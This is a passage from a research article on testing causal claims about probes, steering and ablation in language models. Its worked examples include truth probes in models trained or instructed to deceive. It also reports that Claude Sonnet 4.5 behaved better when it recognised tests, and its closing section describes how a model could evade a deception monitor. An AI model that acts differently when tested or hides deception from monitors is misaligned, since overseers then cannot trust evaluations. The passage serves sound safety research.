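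A fixed probe can also mislead. In a harder version of the game, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. A fixed probe from the original game fell to 0.282 on this version, while newly fitted probes reached 1.000, so both results are worth reporting.

### Steering and ablation in the same game

The direction fitted on both allies and rivals was the better truth probe, but it had a weaker effect on behaviour than the direction fitted on allies alone. Jayabahu steered a second Gemma model at layer 32. This model was instructed, but not trained, to deceive rivals. On rival prompts where the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 16% to 93% with pushes along the direction fitted on allies, but only from 37% to 52% with pushes along the direction fitted on both groups. In the trained model, pushes along the direction fitted on both groups produced at most 2 truthful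 answers in 1,000, even when the push was longer than a typical activation.

These results can't establish that either direction represents the truth, partly because of a floor effect that Jayabahu points out. Each push had the same sign on every prompt, so a direction that simply meant "answer 1" would make answers more truthful when the bit is 1 and less truthful when it is 0. But when the bit was 0, the instructed model never told rivals the truth even without steering, so steering could not make it less truthful.

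In the version with an inferred bit, which avoids the floor, the unsteered Gemma model told rivals the truth 24% of the time when the bit was 1 and 70% when it was 0. Steering along the direction fitted on allies moved these two rates in opposite directions at all nine strengths that changed them. This looks like a bias towards one answer, though Jayabahu notes that it is also compatible with the model using a truth variable.

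The effect of pushing along the direction fitted on both groups is another reason to doubt it. In the simplest high-level model of lying, the network takes the true bit and gives the opposite. If layer 32 held the bit along this direction and later layers inverted it, a push towards 1 should have made the answer 0 more common. In the instructed model, moderate pushes towards 1 instead made the answer 1 more common.

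Ablating one direction left the answers unchanged, but a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly. Even with eight directions removed, new probes performed above chance. Jayabahu rightly draws no conclusion from this about whether the model uses the bit.

### Positions

The meaning of a reading can also change within a few tokens. In a version of the game without the letter code, a truth probe on a trained Llama model worked three tokens before the answer but gave reversed readings at the last token before it. The effect of an edit also depends on its position. For example, an edit at the word "green" worked much better than one at the end of the prompt.

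A description such as "the last token of the user's question" identifies the same position in another model more reliably than counting tokens back from the answer. Llama's chat format inserts more tokens between the user's message and the answer than Gemma's does, so "three tokens before the answer" refers to different kinds of token in the two models.

### Directions that work in one domain and fail in another

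Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, looked for directions that make a model say it cannot tell the answer. They generated pairs of physics videos. One video in each pair shows the outcome. In the other, the outcome can't be determined because a wall hides it (occlusion) or because the video stops while, for example, dice are still tumbling (chaos).

Pramono and colleagues computed each direction as the average activation on the undeterminable videos minus the average on the others, at layer 20 of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B. They then added it while the model processed answerable videos from the other domain. Occlusion directions raised the share of abstentions from 11% to 75%, but chaos directions raised it only from 11% to 15%. The chaos direction did work on chaos videos, where the share reached 70%. The researchers suggest that the occlusion direction carries a general signal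 of missing evidence because a wall makes the lack of evidence obvious, while the chaos direction carries something specific to videos that stop early.

Some of this gap may come from the videos rather than the directions. The transfer test applied the occlusion direction to chaos videos and the chaos direction to occlusion videos, and the occlusion videos seem harder to steer, since even the occlusion direction reached only 46% on them. It is fairer to compare the two directions on the same videos. On occlusion videos, the chaos direction reached roughly 15% against the occlusion direction's 46%, and on chaos videos, the occlusion direction reached 70% against the chaos direction's 90%. The occlusion direction still transfers better, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

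The wording of the prompt mattered even more. When the prompt explicitly allowed the model to answer "I don't know", pushes along directions of all kinds together raised abstention from the 11% baseline to 54%. With a standard prompt, which did not mention abstention, the same pushes raised it only from 0% to 1%. Pramono and colleagues conclude that the standard prompt closes a gate between the internal signal and the output. They found a partial gate in Google's Gemma 4 E4B and none in LLaVA-Video-7B.

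A floor effect could explain this without a gate. A rise from 11% to 54% multiplies the odds of abstaining by about nine. If the baseline under the standard prompt were 0.1%, the same multiplication would raise it to only 0.9%, which fits the result. In Gemma, the odds changed more under the standard prompt, where abstention rose from 3% to 17% and the odds increased almost sevenfold. Under the other prompt, abstention rose from 25% to 39%, which roughly doubled the odds. On either explanation, a researcher who tested Qwen only with the standard prompt would have reported that adding the direction has no effect.

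### Layers, pathways and model size

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models trained on images use something visual when solving text-only problems (*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*). For Meta's Chameleon-7B, they computed a direction by subtracting the average embedding of image tokens from that of text tokens. They then ablated this direction on two text tasks: deciding whether a list of movements leads back to the start, and evaluating Boolean expressions.

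A probe on the full activation told the two tasks apart with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, mainly because the tasks use different words. Projecting the activation onto the single direction also separated them well throughout the first half of the model. The causal effect was far more local. Ablation at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 points and raised it on Boolean expressions by 5.6 points, while ablation at layer 20 changed navigation accuracy by less than 1 point.

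It is less clear that the edit removed spatial reasoning. Each navigation question has only two possible answers, and the unedited model got about 41% right. A model that lost the spatial information should guess and get about 50% right, but accuracy fell to about 14%. The edit must also have made the model give answers in the wrong form or answers that were systematically wrong.

BAGEL, a model from ByteDance, uses one route to understand images and another to generate them, and the results differ between the two. A probe along the direction computed from the understanding route identified the task with 73% accuracy at layer 27, clearly better than probes along random directions. Yet ablating this direction did not selectively damage spatial tasks. Removing 16 directions at once harmed the control tasks more (32.3 points) than the spatial ones (19.7).

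Ablating the direction from the generation route, by contrast, lowered accuracy on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on controls. The same edit also cut accuracy on a set of mathematical word problems by 53.6 points, so the direction was not purely spatial.

The result changed again with model size. In Chameleon-30B, the original kind of direction had no selective effect at any of 19 combinations of layers and strength. Zhang and colleagues then recomputed the direction by running real images through the model as part of complete prompts. Ablating the new direction at layers 12–23 lowered accuracy on navigation by 33.6 points and barely changed accuracy on Boolean expressions. Ablating it at layers 24–35 had no selective effect. The earlier null result therefore came from how they had built the direction.

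The new construction worked in the 7B model too, even though the direction it produced was nearly perpendicular to the original one. So neither is the only direction with this effect.

### Carrying a direction from one model to another

Zhang and colleagues also ablated Chameleon-7B's direction in LLaMA-7B, a text-only model of similar design. Navigation accuracy fell by only 2 points, which they take as evidence that training on images had introduced the effect. This evidence is weak because a direction is a list of coordinates, and there is no reason to expect separately trained networks to use the same coordinates for the same variable. LLaMA-7B could have an equivalent direction with different coordinates.

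Sadeghi and Becker deal with this by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to another's on neutral text, then passing the direction through the map. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance available in the target model. The mean-difference direction kept a smaller share of its steering effect than this in 11 of the 12 model pairs. A transferred direction that still detects the variable may therefore be much worse at controlling the behaviour, so detection and control need separate tests.

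### Languages and the direction of the push

Closely related changes can require steering the same model at different layers. Srivastav (*Steering the Language Axis*, 2026) searched seven models with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters for directions that control the answer's language. At each layer, Srivastav took the principal component that best separated sentences in one language from their translations, and steered along it by multiples of the gap between the two languages' average readings.

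In Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, pushes from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17–23. At layer 18, a strong push made 99% of the output's characters Chinese, compared with 3% for a random push of the same length. Pushes from Chinese to English worked in far more layers, while pushes from English to Spanish worked in two regions, layers 5–7 and 17–21. A test at layer 6 alone could have supported a causal claim about Spanish but counted against the same claim about Chinese.

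Steering towards English was easier than steering away from it in all eight combinations of model and language pair that included English. The largest gap was in Qwen 3.5-9B, where 82.5% of outputs across the tested layers and strengths were successful when steering towards English, compared with 6.6% towards Chinese. An output counted as successful only if it was in the target language and not too repetitive. These percentages depend on which layers and strengths were tested, so they don't estimate how often steering would work with well-chosen settings. Steering between Chinese and Spanish wasn't consistently easier in either direction.

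Ablation had its main effect at yet another layer, the last. Srivastav set the reading to its average over both languages, which avoids assuming that zero is neutral. In the early and middle layers of Qwen 3.5-2B, this left answers mostly in Chinese, but at the last layer it cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%. Srivastav interprets this drop as a fallback to English and does not claim that the direction is strictly necessary for choosing a language.

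Strong steering at late layers damages the text. Every full sweep showed some breakdown, usually beginning about three-quarters of the way through the model. The choice of measure can hide this damage. On 200 school science questions, the strongest setting produced Chinese in every response but no valid final answers. Moderate steering produced Chinese reasoning in 98% of responses and kept accuracy at 80.5%, compared with 92% without steering.

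### Checkpoints

Further training can change a direction's effect even if its coordinates stay the same. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an attempt to explain how post-training, the stage after general pretraining, had changed the model's tendency to take unwanted actions. Using features from a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found that the same feature often affected behaviour differently at different stages of post-training. They also found no clear correlation between a feature's effect under steering and the change in its activation.

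The card gives no figures for these two findings, and the analyses used early versions of the model. Still, the finding is a reason for caution when monitoring a probe during training. Suppose a reading for "unsafe action" doubles between two checkpoints while unsafe actions become more common. The increase and a steering effect measured at the first checkpoint do not together explain the change in behaviour, because the effect may be different at the second.

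One way fine-tuning can change the effect of adding a vector is by moving the activations. *Many Biases, One Circuit*, a 2026 paper on why models give in to misleading cues, compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with a fine-tuned version. It took the average difference between their activations on prompts without cues and added it to the base model at one early layer. The base model's rate of giving in rose from 18% to 87–88%, while a random vector of similar length had no effect. If fine-tuning has already moved the activations this far, adding the same vector again may do little, even if the later layers respond exactly as before.

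Fine-tuning can also change how later layers respond to an added vector. *Steering Awareness* (2025) studied a model fine-tuned to report when a vector had been added to its activations. The researchers fitted one formula to predict how an added vector changes later activations in the base model, and another for the fine-tuned model. When they inserted the predicted changes into the fine-tuned model, only those from its own formula triggered a report. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had redirected an existing pathway. If an effect depends on such a pathway, no reweighting of prompts can carry it over from the base model to the fine-tuned one.

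These changes can be sudden. In one of Jayabahu's training runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of lies told to rivals rose from 95.9% to 96.4% between two measurements, while the AUROC of the final-layer truth probe fell from 0.828 to 0.372. A probe in the middle of the model scored 1.000 at all 41 checkpoints. Checking a direction only at the start and end of training would not show when its meaning changed, and its meaning can change while the behaviour stays nearly constant.

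Comparisons between checkpoints can also exaggerate differences. Jayabahu replaced the activation on a rival prompt with the one from an ally prompt. This changed the answer in 99–100% of trials in a Llama model trained to lie, but in only 51–61% in one instructed to lie. The instructed model lied to rivals only 73.5% of the time before the swap, so the gap is weak evidence that training and instructions produce lies through different mechanisms. In pairs of Gemma and Qwen models that always lied to rivals and always told allies the truth, the swap changed at least 95% of answers whether the model was trained or instructed to lie.

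### What to vary before generalising

A claim needs to be tested only across the conditions it is meant to cover. The researcher varies one condition at a time and keeps the direction, the edit and the measure of behaviour fixed.

| Condition | What to change | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Rival variables | Add prompts on which the variable and its closest rival differ | Whether the effect follows the variable or the rival |
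| Wording | Use paraphrases, and prompts that make the behaviour more or less likely | Changes in odds as well as percentages, if the starting rate is near 0% or 100% |
| Task | Test every direction on every task, including its own | Differences between directions on the same task |
| Position | Choose tokens by their role in the text | Effects that appear at only one token |
| Layer | Test early, middle and late layers, and the neighbours of the best one | Layers that suit one edit or one change of value but not another |
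| Sign | Push both ways, from both starting values | A general bias towards one answer |
| Model | Map or recompute the direction, and choose the layer again on separate prompts | Detection that transfers without control |
| Checkpoint | Test the old direction first, then a recomputed one | Differences that remain when the behaviour is matched |

Testing every combination is impractical, because three settings for each of the eight conditions give 6,561 combinations. Changing one condition at a time from a single starting point takes only 17 runs, but it misses interactions, such as the one between layer and language pair in Srivastav's experiments. Adding a few dozen randomly chosen combinations is a reasonable compromise.

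The most direct test of whether a result will carry is to predict a result that has not been measured yet. For example, a researcher with results from six tasks can leave out each task in turn and predict the effect on it from the other five. If the predictions are often far off, the researcher has no good basis for predicting the effect on a seventh task, even if the average effect over the first six is large.

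## Writing the claim down and judging it

"This direction causes refusal" is incomplete in the same way as "the station is ten minutes away", which means little until we know the starting point and the means of transport. To test the sentence, a researcher has to choose an edit, a run to compare the edited run with, and a population of prompts. The quantity they measure is then

effect = average over prompts x in D of [M(x, edit) − M(x, comparison)],

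where D is the population of prompts and M is the measure of behaviour. A different edit, comparison or population gives a different quantity.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of one-sentence harmful requests, but only 40% after we ablate w and 84% after we ablate a random direction instead. Ablating w then lowers refusals by 50 points compared with the unedited model, and by 44 points compared with the random control. It might lower them by only 5 points on harmful requests inside long documents, and adding w on harmless requests might raise refusals by 20 points. All of these are effects of w on refusal, so anyone who reports only one has to specify which.

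### The quantity, the interventions and the alternatives

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers should state three things with every claim about a model's insides. The *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the question if the researcher could compute it exactly. The *intervention class* is the set of edits the claim covers. The *equivalence class* is the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish.

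In a steering experiment, the estimand could be the change in refusal rate for a given push. The intervention class could be all pushes along w at layer 12 of up to 0.2 times the activation's length. The equivalence class would then contain every account of the model that predicts the same refusal rates under those pushes.

Joshi and colleagues explain the equivalence class with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, so nobody can tell them apart without a magnet. The two-coordinate network whose output was pure noise is similar, because swaps along its probe direction couldn't reveal that the variable had no effect.

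Stating the alternatives is the most useful part of the proposal, because each one suggests an experiment. For steering, Joshi and colleagues list the possibilities that the direction mixes several concepts, that other directions work equally well, and that steering works through a shortcut the model doesn't normally use. Researchers can't list every alternative, but they can name the most plausible ones.

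Their argument about necessity is less convincing. They hold that ablation can't show that a behaviour needs a component, because necessity is a counterfactual claim about a specific input. But researchers can rerun a network exactly, so ablation can show that a particular answer depended on the component, though not that the model has no other way to produce that answer.

### How often the wording goes beyond the evidence

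Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to estimate how common the problem is. They rated each claim twice on Pearl's three levels, once for the method and once for the wording. Probing counted as association, while steering, ablation and DAS swaps counted as intervention. For the wording, "predicts" counted as associational, "mediates" as interventional, and "encodes", "computes" and "*the* circuit" as counterfactual.

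In 99 of the 185 claims with valid scores (53.5%), the wording was at a higher level than the method. The gap was one level for 76 claims, typically when a paper described the result of an activation swap as "the circuit". It was two levels for 23 claims, typically when a paper reported a probing result as "the model encodes X". The rate was about 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the mismatch. The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers.

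These figures are rough, because language models did the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set with human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated the classification with a fixed prompt. Their rates ranged from 34% to 66%, with Opus 4.5 at 42%. The average was 51%, so "about half" is a fair summary, but a different annotator could easily have reported a third or two-thirds.

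Agreement on the wording was only moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The annotators also treated hedged claims such as "may encode" as unhedged. Reclassifying 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional phrasing lowered the rate to 47.0%. Joshi and colleagues say the study measures how readers could misunderstand the claims and isn't evidence that the findings are wrong.

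The word "encodes" shows why the annotators disagreed. The study's codebook classifies it as counterfactual, but the checklist in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. Barez and colleagues also list "P is encoded" among the things a probe can establish. Researchers who mean only that a probe can recover the variable can avoid the ambiguity by writing "readable".

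### A reporting template

The template below has one line for each testing condition, followed by lines for the result and the remaining alternatives.

| Line | What to write |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact checkpoint |
| Site | The layer, token positions and tensor, for both the probe and the edit |
| Direction | The formula, the fitting data and the number of candidates tried |
| Edit | Addition, ablation or swap, and the reading after the edit |
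| Strength | The size of the change relative to the activation's length and to the gap between the classes |
| Prompts | The population, the sampling method and how often the behaviour occurs without an edit |
| Behaviour measure | What counts as a change, and how the researcher checks that the output still makes sense |
| Controls | Random edits of equal size, a swap of the whole activation, or a refit check, depending on the edit |
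| Result | The effect with its uncertainty, separately for each direction of change |
| Alternatives | The plausible explanations that predict the same result |

Joshi and colleagues offer a seven-item checklist with much of the same content. It includes a line for stating where the claim applies "and not beyond". For example, a claim might apply to English subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small but not to other languages or larger models.

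Two measures from Barez and colleagues are useful in the result line. *Coverage* is the share of prompts on which the edit has at least a minimum effect, so it shows whether an average comes from most prompts or only a few. *Specificity* is the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total size of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours.

Suppose an ablation lowers refusals by 60 points and changes scores on two control tasks by 15 and 5 points. Its specificity is 60/80, or 0.75. If the researcher adds eight more control tasks that each change by 5 points, specificity falls to 60/120, or 0.5, even though the ablation is the same. A specificity score is therefore hard to interpret without the list of controls.

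### A scale of wording

Once the template is complete, the evidence determines which word the claim can use.

| Wording | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Readable | The probe beats simple baselines on new inputs, including inputs that separate the variable from its closest rivals |
| Steerable | The behaviour changes with the sign and strength of the push, random pushes of equal length do much less, and the text stays fluent |
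| Needed | Ablating the direction weakens the behaviour much more than equally large random ablations do, and leaves other behaviours mostly intact |
| Partial causal abstraction | A high-level model, fixed in advance, predicts the results of swaps on new input pairs better than its rivals do, both when the output should change and when it should not |

"Needed" is the easiest of these to misread, because it applies only to the direction. To claim that the model needs the *variable*, a researcher also has to remove the other copies and pass the refit check.

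The theory would also let a researcher call a steering result a partial causal abstraction that covers only pushes. Used this way, the term means no more than "steerable", so it is clearer to keep "partial causal abstraction" for results that include swaps.

One of these claims can be true of a direction when the others are not. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Steering along the probe directions had a 0% success rate at correcting them, across several architectures and model sizes. The paper interprets the directions as correlates of the process by which the model commits to an answer, not the mechanism behind it. Failed steering alone can't establish that, since the steering may have been applied at the wrong site or strength. But the result does rule out calling these directions "steerable"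 under the tested conditions.

### A worked example: a truth probe under instructions to deceive

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a truth probe in a model instructed to answer incorrectly. The model read factual statements, for example about cities or inventors, and answered "True" or "False". The probe direction came from an existing method, TTPD, which fits the activations to two properties of each statement, whether it is true and whether it contains a negation, and keeps the part associated with truth. Despite the instruction, the direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

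The researchers then removed this direction and counted how many answers flipped. They also removed sets of 16 features from a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the gap between the "True" and "False" scores was to it. The "shared" features ranked highly on both lists.

| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
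|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The template for this study looks like this:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2-9B-Instruct |
| Site | The residual stream at layer 20, which the probe reads at the final prompt token |
| Direction | The TTPD truth direction, with no settings to tune |
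| Edit | Projection ablation of the direction, or subtraction of the chosen features |
| Strength | Complete removal; the shared features made up 5.7% of the activation's length, and the most aligned features 13.9% |
| Prompts | Statements from six affirmative and six negated sets, all with the instruction to deceive; five samples of 600 |
| Behaviour measure | A flip between "True" and "False"; in the feature ablations, every output was still one of these two words |
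| Controls | 16 random autoencoder features |
| Result | 18.1% of answers flipped after removal of the direction, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points across the five samples |
| Alternatives | Any equally large edit flips as many answers; the edit pushes answers towards "False" whatever the statement |

Filling in the template reveals some missing details. Tiwari and colleagues give the layer for the projection but don't specify whether they removed the direction at only the final token or at every position.

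The random control is also weak because only a few of an autoencoder's features are active at a time, so removing random ones usually does nothing. In this study, removing them left the model's next-token probabilities almost unchanged. A better control for the 18.1% would remove an equally large component along random directions.

The comparison between the two selected sets is more convincing. Removing the features most aligned with the probe took away more than twice as much of the activation's length as removing the shared features did, but flipped about half as many answers. Alignment with the probe is therefore a poor guide to a feature's effect on behaviour, partly because it ignores how strongly the feature is active. Removing 16 features chosen by their actual contribution to the probe's reading flipped 17.6% of answers.

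The effect also depends on how many features they removed. Removing 96 shared features flipped 31% of answers, but removing all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answers the other way.

### One-sided flips

Checking that outputs are still "True" or "False" is useful, but a model that answered "False" to everything would pass, so the direction of the flips also matters. On 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True".

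Much of this imbalance arises because the model had answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times before the edit. The edit flipped 12.1% of the "True" answers and 4.4% of the "False" ones. By rate, the flips are still one-sided, but by a factor of about 3 rather than 20, and the lower rate is based on only four flips.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features control the output rather than restore honesty, since the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. Given that there were 90 flips, about 74 of them must have turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Nearly all of these must have been on true statements that the model had called true despite its instructions. The features may carry evidence of truth, which the model needs to answer "True". But a general push towards "False" would have the same result if the model was least sure of these answers, and the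 experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

### What the study supports

The strongest sentence that the study supports is something like this:

*In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with an instruction to answer factual statements incorrectly, projecting the TTPD truth direction out of the layer-20 residual stream flipped 18.1% of True/False answers, compared with 0.7% for removing 16 random autoencoder features.*

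The direction is "readable" on the scale of wording. It is "needed" for at most a minority of the answers, and a better control would have to confirm this. The study didn't add the direction or swap its value, so it gives no evidence that the direction is "steerable" or a "partial causal abstraction".

The evidence doesn't support the claim that "Gemma uses its truth direction to decide when to lie." Gemma was instructed to deceive in all of the ablations, so we can't tell whether the direction matters more for lying than for answering honestly. Testing the claim would also require a high-level model of lying. The simplest one, in which Gemma works out the truth and gives the opposite answer, already fails on 40% of the unedited statements.

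Another unsupported sentence is "Sixteen features carry two-thirds of the direction's effect." Tiwari and colleagues make a similar claim, because 12.1% is two-thirds of 18.1%. But removing the shared features changed the probe's reading by only about 5% on average, whereas projecting out the direction removes the reading completely. Most of the shared features' effect therefore probably comes from changes perpendicular to the probe direction, so it isn't part of the direction's own effect.

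### Whether causality is needed at all

Some researchers think that this much attention to causal claims is often unnecessary. Neel Nanda and colleagues argue in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should measure progress less by how much of a network they can explain than by their success on *proxy tasks*, which are objective tests on today's models that track a goal for future ones. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.

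Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and their understanding of what was happening inside the model was very incomplete.

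This is a good argument against demanding a full explanation before using a direction, but not against causal evidence, because steering is an intervention. The 8% is informative only if the vector reduced the model's awareness of being tested and didn't produce bad behaviour in some other way, such as by disrupting the model generally. Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. It also counts correctly predicting the results of interventions as a proxy task, for example predicting that ablating a refusal direction will make a model comply with harmful requests. So the pragmatic view doesn't require finding the model's own variables, but it still relies on claims like "steerable" and "needed".

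Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task may not last when conditions change. Several internal explanations could account for the success, and some of them would mean failure at the real goal. Researchers need evidence that rules those explanations out before they can trust the result elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues cite probes built on autoencoder features, which failed on new kinds of data.

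The pragmatists acknowledge this risk. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly endorses the pragmatic view, adds that a proxy task becomes less reliable the harder researchers optimise for it. The two sides disagree mainly about the remedy. Google DeepMind recommends repeatedly looking for ways the proxy could differ from the goal, including by testing on different data. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to work out in advance which conclusions the evidence can support.

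### Do causal directions make better monitors?

If Joshi and colleagues are right, a probe that reads a causally important part of the network should keep working better when the data change. The evidence is mixed. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tests ways to predict whether a model's verdict on a program will be right. When the language changed, a probe on a subspace located with interventions did best for Qwen3-Coder, with an AUROC 0.04 higher than that of the best non-causal method. For gpt-oss, no method was significantly ahead, and predictions didn't transfer reliably between benchmarks for either model.

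The same experiments suggest that the benefit comes from reading the right subspace. Intervening again at prediction time did not significantly improve on a probe that only read the subspace. Interventions may therefore help choose what a monitor reads, even if the finished monitor never intervenes.

Detection can also be more robust than the causal effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied an autoencoder feature that responds to a name when it has a particular role in a sentence. The feature identified the relevant prompts with an AUC of 1.00 on new content and on rephrased prompts, but ablating it had a weaker effect after rephrasing. The paper concludes that the feature is reliable enough for monitoring but much less reliable for suppressing the name.

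On this evidence, a causal role is neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust monitor. Testing the monitor on the kinds of data it will encounter is more informative than testing whether its direction is causal.

The framework of Joshi and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because it requires less for classification than for steering or editing. For a yes-or-no classifier, it is enough to know the activations up to an affine transformation, meaning any reversible stretching, rotation or shift of the space. Two linearly separable groups stay separable after such a change, so the classifier doesn't have to find the one direction that the model uses. Steering requires identifying the subspace that contains the concept, and editing a specific piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual variables.

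Causal evidence matters more if the model can adapt to the monitor. Barez and colleagues warn that models may learn to hide suspicious activity from a monitor. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep the reading of a deception probe low. The model can lower the reading and go on deceiving if its deception doesn't depend on the probe direction. If it does depend on it, lowering the reading is more likely to reduce the deception too, though the model could still learn to use another copy of the information. An ablation done before training can't rule this out, so the developer would have to repeat the ablation after training.

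### Which uses need which claim

| Use | Claim needed | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging conversations for review | Readable | Missed cases and false alarms on realistic data, repeated as the data change |
| Changing behaviour, in deployment or during a safety test | Steerable | The size of the change and the side effects on the intended prompts |
| Suppressing a behaviour by removing a direction | Needed | Whether the behaviour returns with new wording or through another route |
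| Explaining an answer by a variable inside the model | Partial causal abstraction | Swaps on new pairs of inputs, with rival explanations |

Even when a monitor meets its requirement, the developer still has to handle the cases it flags. *Detection Without Correction* found that steering along its probe directions corrected nothing, so it recommends combining detection with another response, such as having the model decline to answer or look up the facts.

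None of the four claims is enough to show that a model is safe. Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to evaluate safety from probe results, although they accept probes for early detection. Advocates of "ambitious interpretability" go further and argue that only a complete understanding of a model can rule out hidden failures. Nobody has such an understanding of a large model, so Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report how much they examined when they find no failures. For example, if a deception probe's score stays low across 10,000 conversations, the developer can report the number of conversations and the probe's known miss rate, but can't conclude that the model never deceived anyone.
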